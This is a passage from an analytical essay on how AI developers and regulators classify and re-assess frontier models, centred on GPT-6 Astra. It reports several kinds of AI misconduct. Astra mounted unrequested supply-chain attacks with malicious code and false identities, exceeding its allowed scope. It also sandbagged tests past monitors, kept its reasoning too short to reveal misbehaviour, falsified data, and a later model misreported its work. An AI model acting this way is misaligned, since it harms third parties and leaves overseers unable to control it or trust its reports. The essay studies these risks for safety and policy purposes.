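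Twenty flaws are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 84% (author's arithmetic). But OpenAI didn't need a precise rate, because a single working attack proves that the model can produce one. It was harder to judge whether a few targets could represent many others.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports weaker abilities than OpenAI found. It concludes that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, since Irregular used different targets, but the difference shows how much the model's classification depends on the meaning of "hardened".

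Later evidence supports the classification. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a test in a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the test in all 11 runs that were not cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 11 is 74% to 100% (author's arithmetic). The models were given a goal but no instructions for reaching it, which is close to OpenAI's second condition. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the task was easier because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a set-up error let the models reach protected services directly.

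### Why lowering a class takes more evidence

The comparison of harms used for rollbacks also explains why suspicion can be enough to raise a model's class but not to lower it. If treating a Critical model as safe would do nine times as much harm as applying needless safeguards, a developer should treat a model as Critical whenever the probability that it is Critical is above 10%, and lower the class only when it is at least 90% sure that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is a rule of this kind, although the company hasn't specified a probability.

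The same asymmetry appears in confidence intervals. A developer cannot rule out a level while the upper limit for the model's ability is above the threshold, and it can lower the class only when the upper limit is below. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that a model is Critical if it can exploit 20% of flaws like those in OpenAI's second set. A model that exploits two of the 20 has an observed rate of 10%, but its interval runs from 3% to 30%, so it stays Critical. If it exploits none, the one-sided upper limit is 14%, and the developer might consider lowering the class. (The figures in this part are the author's arithmetic.)

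That limit applies to what the model did in the test. What it could do depends on how much of its ability the test drew out:

upper limit on true ability = upper limit on measured ability / share of ability drawn out

If the test drew out only half of what the model can do, the limit of 14% becomes 28%, and the developer can no longer rule out the Critical level. A test can understate a model's ability because the model has poor tools or too little time. AISI found that allowing agents more computing power changes their measured capability. The model may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to do badly in a test, could sometimes do so without setting off the monitors built to detect this.

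Adding more test tasks can't rule out the possibility that the test failed to draw out the model's ability. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be Critical or not, and sees a 20% chance of such a failure, in which case even a Critical model would fail every task. If the test otherwise detects Critical models 95% of the time, and models below the threshold always fail, then a result with no successes lowers the probability that the model is Critical from 50% to 19%. With unlimited tasks, the probability would still be 17%, and the developer should keep the safeguards if it is 10% or higher. To lower it further, the developer has to improve the test, for example by having independent experts try to get more out of the model with better tools and further training.

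A model's class can also become outdated when the model itself hasn't changed. The same model can break into fewer systems as defenders repair flaws, or into more as people write better software for directing it. Both are reasons to reassess the model after release, but only the second makes this urgent.

### AISI's test of unrequested attacks

Astra's class describes what the model can do, but its safety also depends on whether it launches attacks nobody asked for. AISI tested this in simulated security exercises and published the results on 28 September 2026 in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave each model a target to break into and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Most exercises began with a summary of earlier attempts, all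 of which had failed.

In a typical serious case, Astra found that the target used a component from a public software project and tried to attack the target through that project (a supply-chain attack). It wrote malicious code, created a false identity and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code. No real person or system was involved, because another language model simulated all the replies.

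According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times, which suggests 450 to 500 runs per model, depending on whether the main figures include ten scenarios that it also analysed separately. For instance, 131 attacks in 449 runs and 28 in 447 would give the published rates, although 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs would too.

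The five runs of each scenario are not independent, so the effective number of runs could be as low as the number of scenarios. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for three possible values of the effective number of runs (author's arithmetic).

| Effective number of runs per model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| About 450 | 25% to 34% | 4% to 9% |
| 90 | 21% to 39% | 3% to 13% |
| 48 | 18% to 43% | 2% to 17% |

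The intervals don't overlap in any row, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The selection of scenarios isn't a plausible explanation either. AISI chose the ten separate scenarios because they had most often provoked Astra in early testing, so including them would make the comparison slightly unfair. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If the 29.2% comes from 500 runs that include them, its rate on the other 90 scenarios was still about 27% (author's arithmetic).

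The difference is harder to interpret than to establish. A model completes an attack only if it both tries and gets far enough:

attack rate = share of runs in which it tries × share of those in which it gets far enough

Many runs ended when a model couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain an email address. Part of Astra's higher rate may therefore reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. How closely to confine the model still depends on the product of skill and willingness.

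Astra may also have attacked more readily partly because it believed its targets were simulated. Souly and colleagues found that it said so more often than the older models did. This is only partly reassuring, because some of its reasons were wrong, and a model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one could attack it. In one run, Astra called a string of characters fake because it counted 63 characters when there were 64.

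AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke attacks on strangers and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks strangers in ordinary use. Within the test, the rate may be too low because some runs reached their limit before the model had finished.

### Why OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way

OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. If the flags are independent and both models did the same tasks, that is a reduction of 53%, with an interval from 30% to 69% (author's arithmetic). In another test, based on the hardest tasks of an existing cyber evaluation, Sol tried to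 attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* emphasises that the model respects explicit restrictions. In AISI's main test, the instructions listed the permitted networks but didn't mention the internet. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", full attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra seems to be better than Sol at obeying a clear limit and worse at recognising one that the instructions only imply.

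On the same ten scenarios, it also asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. Asking is useful when a person is there to refuse, but many companies run agents so that no one has to be available to answer.

OpenAI already knew about the problem when it released Astra. Astra's system card reports an earlier version of AISI's test, in which the model carried out such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the main rate in the new test was 29.2%. The intervals for 12% and 29.2% are far apart, so the change of test explains more of the difference than chance does.

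Astra was already classed as Critical, the highest level, so the September result could not raise its class. The result concerned the safeguards, and AISI concluded that sandboxing (isolating the model from other systems) and monitoring were increasingly vital. OpenAI had already extended automatic monitoring to all of Astra's external use of tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task.

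Yet this safeguard had weakened in one respect. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. The company released Astra anyway because the model followed restrictions better in its tests. OpenAI said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model behaves well, but the system card doesn't give a number for that limit.

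The decision therefore relied heavily on the alignment tests, but Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had doubts about them. In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate with that prompt was below 0.015% (author's arithmetic). But Apollo had only three days to test, and at one reasoning setting, 41% of Astra's runs included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, regardless of the number of runs, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

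### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished bar

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its conduct rather than its risk class. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky. OpenAI was investigating the causes and hoped to build later models on the same base.

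Neither of these reports gives a numerical threshold, nor do the accounts by Zeff and CBS News. Without one, outsiders can't tell how GPT-6.1 Astra differed from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though it had also exceeded its authorisation in AISI's tests. The new model may have been much worse, or it may have been only slightly worse and OpenAI applied a stricter standard after the summer's incidents, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Either would be a defensible reason to stop a release, especially as no customer had the model yet, but another developer would expect quite different decisions in future depending on which was true.

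### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these decisions legal force. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models such as Astra. Most duties for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply.

| Decision | What triggers it | Number in the rule |
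|---|---|---|
| Treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk | Very large training runs, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training |
| Assessing a high-risk system again | A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose | None |
| Correcting, disabling, withdrawing or recalling a high-risk system | The provider has reason to consider that the system no longer complies | None |
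| Updating the safety report on a general-purpose model under the code | Reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier case for its safety no longer holds | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Ordering a developer to reduce a model's risk | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | None |

The one technical threshold, 10²⁵ operations, measures the computing used in training. It is easy to check, but it can't reveal a decline in safety, because a model can stop refusing dangerous requests without using more computing. The classification is also hard to remove. A developer may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must offer new, objective reasons. As in OpenAI's case, whoever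 wants the lower classification has to prove that it is justified.

For high-risk systems, the Act distinguishes a change by the provider from a change in performance. Changes that the provider planned in the original assessment are not substantial modifications, an approach similar to the FDA's change control plans. A hospital model that gets worse because the patients have changed hasn't been modified. Post-market monitoring covers that case by requiring the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Once the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must act immediately.

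"Reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof, so a provider could hardly justify waiting for a p-value below 5% from a small test. Providers must also state how accurate their systems are, which gives monitors a figure to compare with later results. But the Act itself doesn't say whether the observed accuracy or the whole confidence interval has to meet that figure, and with 20 sepsis cases, that choice could decide whether a hospital's alert stays on.

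The code of practice lists events that can undermine an earlier case for safety, such as further training, access to new tools, more computing power during use, or a serious incident. AISI's report on Astra could also qualify, since it gave a much higher attack rate than the earlier test. That would depend on what OpenAI claimed in its own safety report, and the code doesn't require developers to publish those reports in full.

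Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to run its own evaluations matters most here, because the Commission doesn't have to rely on a developer's choice of test.

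### Fixed thresholds or discretion?

Like the criteria in an FDA plan, a threshold fixed in advance stops a developer from excusing a disappointing result. Excusing one is very tempting when a finished model is waiting for release and competitors have just released theirs. Outsiders can also check results against a published threshold. If OpenAI had stated the largest share of runs in which a model may exceed its authorisation, outsiders could have compared GPT-6.1 Astra's result with GPT-6 Astra's, and the same limit would apply to the next model.

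The history of AISI's test shows why it is hard to set a numerical limit. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 10% for unrequested attacks. In the first version of the test, Astra's rate was 12%, with an interval from about 9.5% to 15%, so the measured rate exceeded the limit but the true rate may not have. Astra would clearly have failed in the later version, but it would clearly have passed in the first version when given explicit instructions, with a rate of 0.4% (author's arithmetic). A limit therefore has to specify the test, its version, the instructions and the safeguards in use, and a developer that can change any of these afterwards still has discretion.

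Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a more capable model, and a limit based on that benchmark would have needed replacing within one generation. Discretion lets experts respond to things no existing test measures, such as a working attack on a system nobody had thought to include. OpenAI used discretion this way in August, when it tightened its controls before deciding whether Astra was Critical.

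That was a use of discretion to be more cautious, which is much easier to defend than using it to relax restrictions. A developer could allow its experts to raise a class or stop a release on judgment alone, but require a fixed test and a stated upper limit before it lowers a class or removes a safeguard. The main drawback is that a faulty test could then keep a harmless model restricted, as the misgraded translations might have done if GPT-5.5's hate score had been decisive. The developer would need a way to overrule such a result, but it could let an outside evaluator confirm the fault and publish the reason before the model is released.
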